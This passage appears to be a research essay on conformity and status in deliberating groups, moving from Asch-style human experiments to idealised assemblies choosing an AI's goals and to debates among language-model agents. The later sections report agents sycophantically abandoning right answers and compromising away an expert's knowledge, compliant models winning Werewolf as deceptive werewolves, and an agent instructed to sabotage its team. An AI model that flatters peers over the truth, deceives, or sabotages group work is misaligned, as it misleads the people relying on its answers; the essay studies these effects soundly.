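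When an ally gave correct answers for six trials and then joined the majority, subjects began to conform about as often as if they had never had one. When the ally instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, subjects' errors rose less.

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments of this kind, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people conformed on 29 per cent of the trials where the group was wrong, and on 25 per cent in the closest replications of Asch's work. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s. It was higher in collectivist cultures, where people give more weight to the goals of their family or community when these conflict with their own.

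In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25 per cent.

They also asked yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, which are closer to the questions an idealised assembly would face. 72 per cent of subjects said that trade unions should have more power when the rest of the group said so, but only 29 per cent did when the rest of the group said the opposite. Across five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

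This figure isn't comparable with the one for lines, though Franzen and Mader consider the two remarkably close. The figure for lines is the increase in errors when the group was wrong, from almost none without the group. The figure for politics is the difference between answers given after a group pushed one way and answers given after a group pushed the other, so if the two groups had equal effects, each moved answers by about 19 points. The subjects also gave their answers aloud, so they may have changed what they said without changing their minds.

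Franzen and Mader describe an older experiment by Richard Crutchfield that has a clearer comparison. Among people who answered alone, 19 per cent agreed that a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened. Of those under group pressure, 58 per cent agreed, even though their answers were anonymous.

### Approval and evidence

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for following a group. People may go along to meet others' expectations, which is normative influence, or because they treat others' answers as evidence about what is true, which is informational influence.

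Carol enters a meeting thinking an AI should not help people give up their capacity for grief, and leaves saying it should. If someone gave her a good argument, that is persuasion, and the argument could have convinced her as well in an anonymous letter. If she decided that twenty thoughtful people were unlikely to be wrong, that is informational influence. If she still disagrees but went along to avoid being difficult, that is normative influence. Informational influence can produce a cascade, but people can also conform without one, for example when everyone votes at once and the minority then gives way.

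Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences by changing Asch's procedure. Some of their students sat face to face with the people giving wrong answers. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights showed what the others had supposedly chosen. Each student had 24 chances to copy a wrong answer.

| What the students did | Average number of errors copied, out of 24 |
|---|---|
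| Answered face to face | 7.08 |
| Answered anonymously | 5.92 |
| Answered anonymously, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Answered anonymously, after writing their own answer on a pad and before erasing it | 3.90 |
| Answered anonymously, after writing their own answer on unsigned paper | 1.37 |
| Answered anonymously, after writing their own answer on signed paper | 1.38 |

Anonymity reduced errors by only about one in 24. Many students did not realise that they were anonymous, and the effect might have been larger if they had. But anonymous students still made far more errors than people working alone, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students were also using the others' answers as information.

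This can't explain all of the remaining errors. Writing down an answer first removed most of the errors, even though it didn't make the other students' answers any less reliable. Part of the reason may be that a written answer is harder to misremember, especially as the students judged half of the lines from memory. Deutsch and Gerard also thought that people feel some pressure to be true to their own judgement, and that writing it down strengthens this pressure.

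Most surprisingly, students competing for the prize copied more than twice as many mistakes as other anonymous students. The prize was theatre tickets for the five groups with the fewest errors, so a student who copied a mistake made her own group less likely to win. Seven of the 15 competing students mentioned feeling an obligation to the rest of their group, while nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did. The prize may also have made the others' answers seem more reliable, since everyone had a reason to be careful. Each of these conditions had between 11 and 15 students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

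### When following the group is right

Informational influence can be rational even when the task looks easy. Suppose that everyone picks the right line 99 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. A student sees that line 1 matches, but three others say line 2. Each of their answers favours line 2 by 99 to 1, and his own observation favours line 1 by 99 to 1. The odds that he is the one who is wrong are therefore

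99³ ÷ 99 = 9,801 to 1.

On these assumptions, the students who trusted their own eyes were the irrational ones. Deutsch and Gerard similarly say that a student with his eyes closed might feel safe risking his life on the group's unanimous answer.

But it is hard to believe that the errors were independent. Three people who make the same obvious mistake are more likely to be copying one another or seeing the same illusion than to have erred by chance. Many of the subjects who went along with the group in Asch's experiments suspected one of these explanations. If the others were only repeating the first speaker, their three answers count as one, and the odds are even. The agreement of 99 copies in an idealised assembly might not count for much more than one answer either, as with the people who all read one report about the well.

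### Drifting together or changing places

Asch's groups gave no reasons for their answers, but members of an assembly would, so when their opinions converge it is hard to tell whether they were persuaded or only conformed. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the difference in two large online Deliberative Polls by checking whether participants changed places with one another in the range of opinions.

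Suppose four people rate a proposal 1, 3, 7 and 9 out of 10. After a discussion, their ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 7. They may all have moved halfway towards the average of 5, in which case the most sceptical member is still the most sceptical. Or the person who started at 1 may have moved to 6 and the person who started at 9 to 4, while the other two stayed at 3 and 7. The final set of ratings is the same, but in the second case some people have changed their minds enough to alter the order from most to least sceptical.

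Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures this by comparing every pair of people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs that swapped) ÷ all pairs.

If everyone moves halfway to the average, all six pairs keep their order and τ is 1. In the other case, three pairs keep their order and three swap, so τ is 0. Goyal and colleagues call this reordering opinion mixing.

The first poll involved 6,342 people in 32 countries and the second 1,529 people in four. Control groups answered the same surveys twice without any briefing or discussion. The typical value of τ was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for controls in the first poll, and 0.33 and 0.39 in the second. Participants mixed more than controls on 97 per cent of questions in the first poll and 93 per cent in the second.

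The controls' opinions became less spread out on nearly every question, although they had not talked to anyone. Participants' opinions became more spread out on 39 per cent of questions in the first poll and 9 per cent in the second. A study that measured only convergence and had no control group could have mistaken the effect of answering a survey twice for conformity.

Goyal and colleagues take the mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their opinions, but other explanations are possible. Participants also read balanced briefing materials and heard from experts, so the discussions may not have caused the difference. Even the controls' answers changed order a great deal, which suggests many people had no settled opinion to begin with.

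Conformity could also produce opinion mixing, because participants talked in small groups but Goyal and colleagues compared them across the whole poll. Someone who starts at 3 might join an enthusiastic group and end at 8, while someone who starts at 7 joins a sceptical group and ends at 2. Their order has reversed, even if each only adopted their group's opinion. Mixing is therefore evidence against everyone drifting towards the same average, but not against conformity within each group.

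Transcripts from a third event, with 116 groups at American colleges, give some idea of why people changed their views. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal shifted further towards it, and so did even those members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, which suggests that conformity does not explain all of the shift. If people were persuaded by arguments they had not heard before, we might expect new ideas to strengthen the link too, but Goyal and colleagues found no sign of this. This part of the study had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already changed their minds.

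### The argument that idealisation removes conformity

The case for expecting idealised people not to conform is simple:

1. People conform because they fear disapproval.
2. Idealised people would not have this fear, or would have nothing to fear.
3. So idealised people would not conform.

Fear of disapproval explains some conformity. Macmillan's *14.2 Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, a section of a psychology textbook, reports that Asch thought the influence in his experiments was more normative than informational. Some of his subjects took their disagreement with the group as a sign that something was wrong with them, which they had to hide no matter what.

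Others quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, and some said they did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Franzen and Mader used a questionnaire to measure their subjects' need for approval, and in the sample as a whole the scores did not predict who conformed. Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments where the majority would learn the subject's answer and those where it would not, but only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority.

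The students competing for theatre tickets are an even harder case for the argument. They were anonymous, and several of them mentioned obligation, which is usually a good motive. Making people more considerate could worsen this kind of conformity, unless they also understood that reporting what they saw was the most considerate thing they could do for the group.

Whether idealised people would still fear disapproval depends on the proposal. Asch's subjects agreed almost unanimously that independence was better than conformity. Yudkowsky's proposal would make them more like the people they wished to be, so they would presumably conform less. This is probably the best evidence for the argument, though it comes from American students in the 1950s. Christiano's emulated person and Carlsmith's ghosts, however, would start with their ordinary fears.

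Giving such people a setting in which dissent is safe would not be enough. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), the experimenters told the majority not to argue with the subject, look directly at him or act surprised by his answers. He risked little by disagreeing, apart from some awkwardness in front of people who were mostly not his friends. Many subjects conformed anyway, so the fear of dissenting would itself have to be removed.

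Idealised people might still conform because of informational influence, and better motives could strengthen it. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which people identified suspects after hearing two others give the same wrong answer. When the task was easy, the chance of a cash prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15 per cent. When it was hard, the prize increased conformity. The experiment had only 90 participants and other studies of payment have had mixed results, but the pattern makes sense. When accuracy matters, people rely on their own judgement if they can see the answer and look to others if they can't. Members of an idealised assembly would care a great deal about getting hard questions right, so they might conform more.

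### Should people stop wanting to agree?

The argument also assumes that a desire to agree is a weakness. Some people value sharing convictions with their community, and might still do so after learning everything and thinking it over for a century. Bond and Smith's results suggest that agreement matters more in some cultures than in others. Removing the desire to agree from everybody would therefore favour some cultures over others, which Yudkowsky's proposal is supposed to avoid.

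But people can value agreement without misreporting what they think. Carol could say that she believes grief is worth keeping, which would give the others her evidence, and then accept the majority's verdict so that the group can act together.

If she hides her view instead, her desire for agreement doesn't help the group choose a verdict, because unanimous support for A would satisfy it just as well as unanimous support for B. Among people who care more about agreement than about the question, whoever speaks first could decide the verdict, and that verdict would fail the working test. An assembly has good reason to respect its members' wish to agree, but it should find out what they think before that wish affects their answers.

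Yudkowsky wanted to include the social forces that make people nicer, but some of these work through other people's expectations, so removing social motives altogether would remove them too. If opponents of immigration in the Finnish experiment softened their views partly to avoid seeming unkind to an immigrant in their group, they would have softened them less if they hadn't cared what others thought. That change may matter even if it began as a performance, because people often become kinder by first trying to appear kind.

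Social pressure can also support independence. Deutsch and Gerard note that a group can expect its members to respect their own experience and say what they think. Someone who no longer cares about others' expectations will not respond to that one either. It would be better to keep people's concern for one another and change what they expect of one another, but that is much harder to specify than removing a fear.

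### Copies who live together for a thousand years

Asch's experiment lasted about 20 minutes, whereas some proposals allow an assembly of copies to live together, cut off from everyone else, for as long as they like. A critic of indirect normativity has listed social pressures among the ways such a process could go wrong, along with people becoming "very twisted" in an ideal environment in ways nobody can yet predict.

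Pressure to conform could develop among idealised deliberators even if none of them arrived with it. Copies of one woman might agree early on not to reopen settled questions, because doing so wastes time. After a few centuries they might consider it rude to reopen one, and after a few more, a sign of untrustworthiness. A copy who raised doubts would then have reason to fear disapproval, even though none of the copies feared it at the start.

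A little evidence suggests that conformity can persist or build up. Asch found that people who began by going along with the group were unable to stop as the trials continued. Deutsch and Gerard's students judged one set of lines from memory and another with the lines in view. Those who started with the memory set, which was harder, copied more errors over the whole experiment, an average of 5.71 compared with 4.12 for those who started with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard thought that giving in once made it easier to give in again. In the American experiments that Bond and Smith analysed, people conformed less to a majority from outside their own group, and a majority made up of one's own copies would be as far from an outside group as possible. Judging a few dozen lines is very different from deliberating for a thousand years, but these results give no reason to expect that time alone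 would reduce conformity.

A defender of idealised deliberation can reply that the deliberators would know all this, and could keep part of the assembly separate to examine the rest from outside. Wiser people with more time should be able to anticipate any problem we can anticipate today, and they could fix any problem that people can fix by noticing it. The critic answers that they might notice too late, after they had changed themselves. He would want many different people in the assembly, so that someone thinks of the problems the others miss, but he admits that a larger assembly is also more likely to fail because of its social dynamics.

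The defender's reply works better for some pressures than for others. Members who remember how they used to argue might well notice that some questions have become rude to ask. But every subject who yielded in Asch's experiments underestimated how often they had yielded. People would therefore need to know their own minds much better to detect conformity in themselves.

Noticing conformity is also not enough to prevent it, since many subjects who suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker still gave the majority's answer. Having an ally helped them much more than their suspicions did. Members kept outside the main assembly could be such allies, provided that they had not grown up under the same pressures and did not need the others' approval to report what they found.

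## Status and unequal influence

Asch's subjects faced a majority of apparent equals, and it took about three of them to have much effect. In many groups one person is enough, if he is a captain or a doctor or just sounds sure of himself. Following him may be sensible, since captains and doctors often know more. His influence becomes a status effect when it is greater than his knowledge warrants, which can happen even when nobody is afraid.

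### Bomber crews and juries

American B-26 bombers carried a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. In *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decisions in B-26 Crews*, Torrance (1954) studied how these crews reached joint answers on the ground. One problem described a man who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He makes $20, but many people get this wrong. Pilots who had the right answer persuaded their crews more than nine times in ten, compared with about six times in ten for gunners.

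*Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) summarises Torrance's finding that pilots had the most influence in aircrews and gunners the least, even when the pilot was wrong. The same order appeared when crews made up a story about an ambiguous picture, a task unrelated to flying.

Unlike crews, who get used to obeying their pilot, jurors have no ranks. In the 1950s Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues had people from real jury pools listen to a recorded trial and deliberate in groups of twelve. If all the jurors had talked equally, each would have done 8.3 per cent of the talking. Business proprietors averaged about 12 per cent and labourers about 6, while men averaged about 10 and women about 7. Sex and occupation also affected whom the jurors chose as foreman and whom they considered competent.

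These figures don't prove that anyone had too much influence, because a proprietor might know more than a labourer about what an injury costs, or just have more to say. To separate the effect of rank from that of knowledge, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed.

### How rank becomes an expectation

Berger and colleagues explain such results with what was later called expectation states theory. It applies to groups whose members want to get the right answer and think it legitimate to use one another's opinions. Most idealised assemblies also meet these conditions.

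A trait such as sex, race, education or military rank is a diffuse status characteristic if people value one state of it above another, associate particular abilities with each state, and also associate general qualities with it, such as being intelligent. Suppose that a professor and a student have to solve an unfamiliar puzzle together, and each knows only the other's title. The theory describes what follows in four steps:

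1. The difference in title comes to mind, because it distinguishes them.
2. They treat it as relevant to the puzzle unless they already believe that it isn't. Most people don't expect professors to be better at basketball, but nobody has a prior belief about an unfamiliar puzzle.
3. They expect the professor to do better.
4. They act accordingly. The student asks for the professor's opinion more often, the professor offers more suggestions and gets more praise for them, and the student gives way when they disagree.

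Berger and colleagues call the second step the burden of proof process because a trait counts until there is reason to think it irrelevant.

They tested the theory on 180 Air Force staff sergeants. Each sergeant judged whether a large rectangle contained more black or more white. The two areas were nearly equal, so the task was ambiguous, but the experimenters told him there was a correct answer. He chose, saw his partner's supposed choice on a panel of lights, and then gave a final answer. Some sergeants believed their partner was a captain, others that he was an airman third class. The experimenters also told some sergeants that they had scored lower than the captain or higher than the airman on an army test.

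| What the sergeant knew about his partner | Kept his own answer against an airman | Kept his own answer against a captain |
|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 81% | 75% |
| Rank and relative test score | 82% | 74% |
| Rank, relative test score, and that the test predicted success at this task | 88% | 74% |

With rank alone the gap was only six points. No group had a partner of equal rank, so captains may have gained influence, or airmen may have lost it. But the design rules out some obvious explanations. The partner came from a distant unit, so he had no command over the sergeant, and neither man could see or hear the other. The experimenters stressed that only the final answer had to be correct, and that it didn't matter whether it matched the first. The sergeants were probably not trying to please anybody. They used their partner's rank because it was the only clue they had about who was right,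 even though it wasn't evidence about the rectangles themselves.

An earlier experiment by James Moore had a similar result with 85 junior college students. Those who thought their partner was at a nearby high school stuck to their own answers more often than those who thought their partner was at Stanford. Telling them that students from the higher-status school did better at the task made little difference.

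### Sanders's case against deliberation

The political scientist Lynn Sanders drew on jury research in *Against Deliberation* (1997) to question whether citizens should settle public matters by reasoned discussion. Her objection holds even if quiet people learn to argue and a chairman guarantees them a turn, because being heard also depends on the listeners. They may discount a good argument because of who makes it, while sincerely believing that they are judging the argument. The speaker can't solve this by arguing better, since such listeners will discount the better argument too.

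Sanders also thought that the usual standards of deliberation, such as being calm, moderate and concerned with the common good, favour people who already talk that way. If so, a group can follow every rule of good deliberation and still reproduce the status ranking it started with. Its members would then regard the verdict as more legitimate because they had deliberated. Sanders suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to present it as an argument that everybody should accept.

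This objection would apply in full to an assembly that chose an AI's goals, because the assembly's agreement is supposed to give the verdict its authority. The objection is hard to test, however, since a listener who rejects an argument may have rejected it on its merits. Sanders is most convincing where listeners accept the same argument more readily from one speaker than from another, as Torrance's crews did with the arithmetic.

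The choice of voting rule can reduce some of the inequality. In 2012 Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker reported on 94 groups of five people who discussed how to redistribute income. They varied the number of women in a group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Overall, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared when a few women deliberated under a unanimity rule, or when many did so under majority rule. Four men can outvote one woman under majority rule, but under unanimity they need her agreement and so have to listen to her. Neither rule is best in general, because unanimity strengthens any minority, including a minority of men.

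### Deference that the evidence supports

Equal influence would not be ideal either. Suppose that A and B are equally likely at first, that members' errors are independent, and that a member is right with probability *p*. The best way to combine their votes gives each member the weight

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time gets about 0.4. The better judge should therefore outweigh five of the weaker ones but not six.

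A group can give one member too little influence or too much. If one member is right 90 per cent of the time and two are right 60 per cent of the time, the group will be right 90 per cent of the time if it follows the expert, but only 79 per cent of the time if it takes a simple majority vote. If all three are right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time, but this falls to 70 per cent if two of them always follow the third because he outranks them.

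On questions of value, nobody has a track record from which to calculate *p*. A nurse who has looked after hundreds of bereaved people can tell an assembly a lot about grief, and her reports deserve extra weight. It's much less clear whether her experience makes her a better judge of whether an AI should help people give up their grief. The working test still applies. If everyone had heard her reports in full, but members moved towards her view when they believed she was the nurse and away from it when they believed somebody else was, her title would be influencing them beyond the evidence she gave.

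### Experts who want to look like experts

Unequal standing can also distort what respected members say. In *Information Aggregation in Debate* (2001), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen studied rational experts who don't care which verdict wins but want to appear well informed.

Suppose that half of all experts are good, with evidence that points the right way 90 per cent of the time, and the other half might as well toss a coin. Nobody knows which kind a given expert is, including the expert. The audience thinks A is 75 per cent likely, and Ann's evidence favours B. Since evidence from a random expert is right 70 per cent of the time, A is still about 56 per cent likely. The audience takes her statement as an honest report of her evidence and later learns the truth. It will then put the chance that she is a good expert at 64 per cent if she was right and 17 per cent if she was wrong. Before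 the truth comes out, she can expect an average rating of

- 0.56 × 64 + 0.44 × 17 ≈ 43 per cent if she says A, and
- 0.44 × 64 + 0.56 × 17 ≈ 38 per cent if she says B.

She says A. An audience that can follow her reasoning will realise she would have said A anyway, so it learns nothing from her.

This looks like a cascade, but the remedy for a cascade does not work here. In a cascade, Carol could help the others by adding that her own evidence pointed to B. Ann won't disclose such evidence of her own, because when A is probably true, having evidence for B suggests that she is a bad expert.

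The problem gets worse if nobody ever learns the truth, as on most questions of value. The audience can then judge Ann only against its own opinion. If it took her at her word, it would rate her at 58 per cent for saying A and 38 per cent for saying B, so she would do better by saying A even if she had proof of B.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that it is not always best for junior members to speak first, although this is often suggested to stop them copying their seniors. Suppose again that the audience thinks A is 75 per cent likely, or 3 to 1. A junior expert's evidence is right 60 per cent of the time and a senior's 80 per cent. If the junior goes first, evidence for B only lowers the odds to 2 to 1, so she says A whatever she has found. If the senior goes first and reports evidence for B, the odds fall to 3 to 4. The junior's evidence then determines which answer is more likely, so she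 reports it honestly. If the audience had begun undecided, it would have been better to hear the junior first. The best order therefore depends on what the group already believes and how able each speaker is. Where nobody can measure ability, a designer would often have to guess.

It would help if Ann no longer cared how able she looked, or if she cared more about the verdict. Better reasoning would not help, because she already reasons perfectly.

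### More information, and new kinds of rank

Equal information should remove status effects that arise because people know too little about one another. Clark (2015), in *How Cohesion Motivation in Task Groups Affects Status and Influence*, notes that group members can correct judgements based on gender, race or age if they have information that contradicts them, but that they often lack it. An idealised assembly could tell all its members exactly how reliable the others were on the question at hand, so a rational listener would not need a person's title to judge their reliability.

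Actual people may keep relying on a title even when they have accurate information about ability. Berger and colleagues describe an experiment in which white junior-college students judged rectangles with a partner. How firmly the students resisted the partner's influence depended on the partner's race or school, but this effect weakened when they learned that the partner was their own age. Age has no bearing on skill at this task, so the students seem to have averaged all the known similarities and differences, relevant or not. If idealised people did the same, accurate information about ability would dilute the effect of rank without removing it. To remove it, they would also need to reason better about which information is relevant.

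A group that expects little from Bob will ask him fewer questions, so he has fewer chances to show that it is wrong. Even members who reason correctly from everything they have seen of him can then underestimate him. Carlsmith's ghosts have enough time to hear everyone out, but they would do so only if they thought it worthwhile.

Idealisation could create new differences in status too. If the designers make everyone think a thousand times faster, a person who used to need ten minutes to compose a reply will still take ten times as long as one who needed a minute, so the faster person will usually speak first. Some members will also argue more eloquently than others. A perfect reasoner could correct for eloquence if she knew how much it had swayed her, but that is hard to tell when the eloquent speaker also thought of the argument.

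Copies are a bigger problem. If one woman sends 100 copies of herself to an assembly with 100 other people, and everyone gets equal speaking time, her copies get half of it. Giving each original person one share of the time, however many copies they make, would fix this. But copies become different from one another over the centuries, and at some point they would have a fair claim to separate shares.

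Running some members on faster hardware, even for purely technical reasons, might lead the others to treat them as wiser. In another experiment that Berger and colleagues report, researchers tested people on an ability unrelated to the rectangle task and paid high scorers 25 cents a trial and low scorers 10 cents. They told them that they were using the unrelated score because they were short of time. The score still affected who gave way to whom.

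### Would an idealised person still want status?

A wish to be right is enough to produce the effects that Berger and colleagues describe. Ann's problem comes from a wish to look right, which an idealised person may or may not keep.

In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, who has written about the philosophy of AI alignment, noted that people use morality partly to signal to one another and to coordinate. He asked whether an idealised self should live in a setting where people still use it in these ways. Carlsmith replied that he usually starts with ghosts who stand outside society and so do little signalling. Dai then asked whether the ghost inherits the desire for status, and how that would affect its thinking. He also asked whether the ghost might adjust its conclusions to make them more acceptable to the people the real person has to live among.

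Carlsmith answered that the desire for status would probably fade. In the meantime, the ghost could imagine how impressed hypothetical peers would be, or try to win status for the Joe it left behind. Dai was not persuaded, and asked why he should picture his own idealised self this way when he knew of no reason to.

I think Dai is right that Carlsmith's reply leaves something out. The reply could be a prediction that anyone who sees the whole world vividly will care less about their own standing. That may well be true of Carlsmith, but some people have stayed vain despite learning a great deal. Or it could be a choice to idealise people in a way that weakens their desire for status, and someone would have to defend that choice. Yudkowsky's proposal has a defence, since many people wish they cared less about what others think of them, but that defence would not apply to somebody who is proud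 of being ambitious.

The desire for status may also have shaped a person's convictions before the idealisation begins. Dai has described human morality as driven by default by a competition for status, which can magnify a historical accident to an absurd degree while feeling like moral progress to the people involved. Someone whose convictions formed this way could lose all interest in status and still hold them.

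Much the same point came up in a question about people who want their moral views frozen, posted under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*. June Ku, whose project the talk presents, replied that status games are one cause of people's views and correct reasoning is another. Her proposed AI would work out which standards a person implicitly appeals to when reflecting, then follow only the correct reasoning from those standards. She thought this was a bigger problem for Christiano's proposal, because it simulates the whole person, biases included, and then needs extra mechanisms to correct for them.

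Ku's approach would deal with a man who believes something only because it impresses his friends, provided his own standards condemn believing things for that reason. It works less well for a man whose standards came from a status game. If he has learned to treat the approval of a certain elite as a mark of truth, reasoning correctly from his standards will lead him to keep deferring to that elite. Ku would accept only standards that people really use in reflection, which excludes some of these cases. But a computer then has to separate a person's basic standards from his habits of deference, and nobody has shown that the two are separate in the brain.

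### Do language-model agents follow the expert?

Language-model agents can make the opposite mistake from Torrance's crews. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents on problems that psychologists have long used with people. In one, the team has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. One agent received the information behind NASA's ranking. The agents talked for four rounds and then voted.

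Teams that did not know which agent was the expert made errors about 79 per cent larger than the expert made alone. When the researchers identified the expert and worded the instructions to encourage deference, the errors were 82 per cent larger. Identifying the expert also made little difference on a similar problem about a fire at sea. It may have helped on a third problem, about choosing a student president, where the excess error fell from 99 to 74 per cent, but the uncertainty is nearly as large as that change.

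The transcripts show teams losing the expert's knowledge through compromise. In one exchange, the expert explained that the portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew was on the light side of the moon and its spacesuits controlled their own temperature. Another agent praised these points, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three problems, teams did significantly worse the more their members proposed such compromises and the more the expert accommodated them. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. These results come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024.

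Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams, some with stronger models, on sets of exam questions. Teams that were not told which member was the expert scored up to 41.1 per cent below a hypothetical team that always picks an agent with the right answer if there is one. The researchers wrongly describe this figure as the shortfall from a team's best member, even when the team is told who the expert is. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the hypothetical team would have scored 47.5 per cent. Uninformed teams scored 28 per cent, informed teams 36, and the best single model 29. Informed teams beat the best single model on four of the five sets. They had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers used the answer key to decide which agent to call the expert on each question, but the agents did make some use of the label.

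According to Pappu and colleagues, human teams match their expert once they know who it is, but do less well when they have to find the expert themselves. *Enhancing Team Performance*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, compares groups with a baseline in which a group always adopts the correct answer if any member has it. If a fraction *p* of people can solve a puzzle, a group of *r* people contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*. With *p* at 30 per cent, a group of four should therefore succeed 76 per cent of the time. Groups that talk freely generally fall well short of this baseline.

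All the expert labels in these experiments were accurate, so the moon problem does not establish that language-model agents are immune to status. A test for a status effect would have to give the label to an agent with no special knowledge and check whether the others followed it. In the closest test, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but they did not call it an expert. It did little damage, which is consistent with the agents tending to average everyone's views.

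Some evidence suggests that agents respond to who is speaking. In 2025 Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li compared how agents treated answers labelled as their own and answers labelled as a peer's. The label often made a difference, and agents gave undue weight to a peer's answer far more often than to their own. Removing the labels reduces this bias. The labels carry no rank, so the result concerns deference to peers in general more than status.

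Whether an assertive manner brings influence is a separate question. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, first gave 12 models a questionnaire asking whether they preferred to persuade or accommodate others. The models then played Werewolf, a game in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves kill a player, and each day the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote to eliminate one player.

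The more persuasive models won about 40 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 57 per cent for the more compliant models, which were also better at working out who was who. He et al. suggest that assertive players draw suspicion. However, all 12 models scored between 86 and 95 on a scale where 100 is the most persuasive, so even the "compliant" ones usually preferred to persuade. The models also differed greatly in age and ability, and the experiment did not measure who changed whose mind.

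Compliance also helped dishonest players. Werewolves won 9 out of 20 games in each of two line-ups when more compliant models played them. With more persuasive models in those roles, they won 2 out of 20 in each. The models playing the other roles also changed, so compliance may not explain the whole difference. If compliance explains much of it, an agreeable member could still mislead an assembly that guarded only against its most forceful members.

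This experiment provides little evidence about people. Twelve people qualified to play, after He and colleagues had excluded anyone with a very compliant score, and they played 20 games, each alongside seven models. People scored as more compliant than the models on the questionnaire. The werewolves won 8 of the 10 games in which a person was one of them, but ten games can't show that compliance was the reason without a more persuasive group of people for comparison.

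## Convergence and deference in debates between language-model agents

Most research on discussion between language-model agents uses multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The questions usually have known answers, so researchers can count how often agents give up right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. Unlike in studies of people, researchers can also return an agent to its state before it read the others' answers and have it think again alone.

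### Three rounds on a treasure chest

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure that many later experiments follow. In one of its problems, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so there are 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all.

Two copies of the same model first answered separately. One could not complete its algebra, guessed that there were 40 rubies and answered 225. The other answered 595. In the second round, each copy received the other's answer and working, and a request to update its own answer. The first now accepted that there were 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560, while the second kept to 595. In the third round, the first copy wrote that it agreed with the second, and both answered 595.

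Du and colleagues compared debate between agents to a person who solves an exam question in two ways and looks again if the results differ. An agent that can't solve a problem may still recognise a good solution or spot a mistake in another agent's. If so, debate should do better than a vote, which can only choose among answers that agents already have. In some debates, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still found the right one.

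The first results were encouraging. After two rounds of debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo got 82 per cent of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67 per cent for one copy and 69 per cent for a vote without discussion. On school maths problems, debate scored 85 per cent, one copy 77 per cent and a vote 81 per cent. Each test used only a hundred problems, so the four-point advantage of debate over voting on school maths could easily be chance.

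The agents were fairly "agreeable", and instructions that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Some debates converged on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

### Right answers abandoned

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. They tested ten three-agent panels made up of different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Two rounds of debate lowered accuracy in all ten panels on common-sense questions, in seven on general exam questions and in four on school maths problems.

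The largest loss and the largest gain were both on the exam questions. A panel of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 per cent, while a panel with one agent of each kind rose from 58 to 63 per cent. Many of the other changes were a point or two, within the experiment's uncertainty.

When agents changed their answers, they moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This could happen without any deference if the agents started out mostly right. For example, an agent that starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and changes a tenth of each at random, loses 8 right answers and gains at most 2.

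Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, much like Asch's subjects when they had no ally. This may be deference, but switching can also be rational when two equally reliable peers disagree with an agent.

Wynn and colleagues also told the agents to maximise a payoff of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned, and in many cases the number rose. Franzen and Mader's subjects conformed less when they could earn real money for accuracy, but an imaginary payoff may have little effect on a language model. The agents may also have been treating their peers' answers as the best evidence they had, in which case a reward for accuracy would give them no reason to stop deferring.

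### Measuring sycophancy between agents

An agent is sycophantic towards a peer when it agrees more than the peer's argument or reliability warrants. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) similarly define sycophancy as putting harmony ahead of the task. They studied panels of two and three agents running on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B over five rounds of debate.

The results cover questions on which the agents disagreed and at least one started with the right answer. Without a judge, two-agent panels failed to end in unanimous agreement on that answer 55 to 86 per cent of the time, and three-agent panels 27 to 52 per cent of the time. These failures include debates that ended in disagreement, so they do not all show a correct agent abandoning its answer. Three-agent panels also often have an easier task, because two of the three agents may be right from the start.

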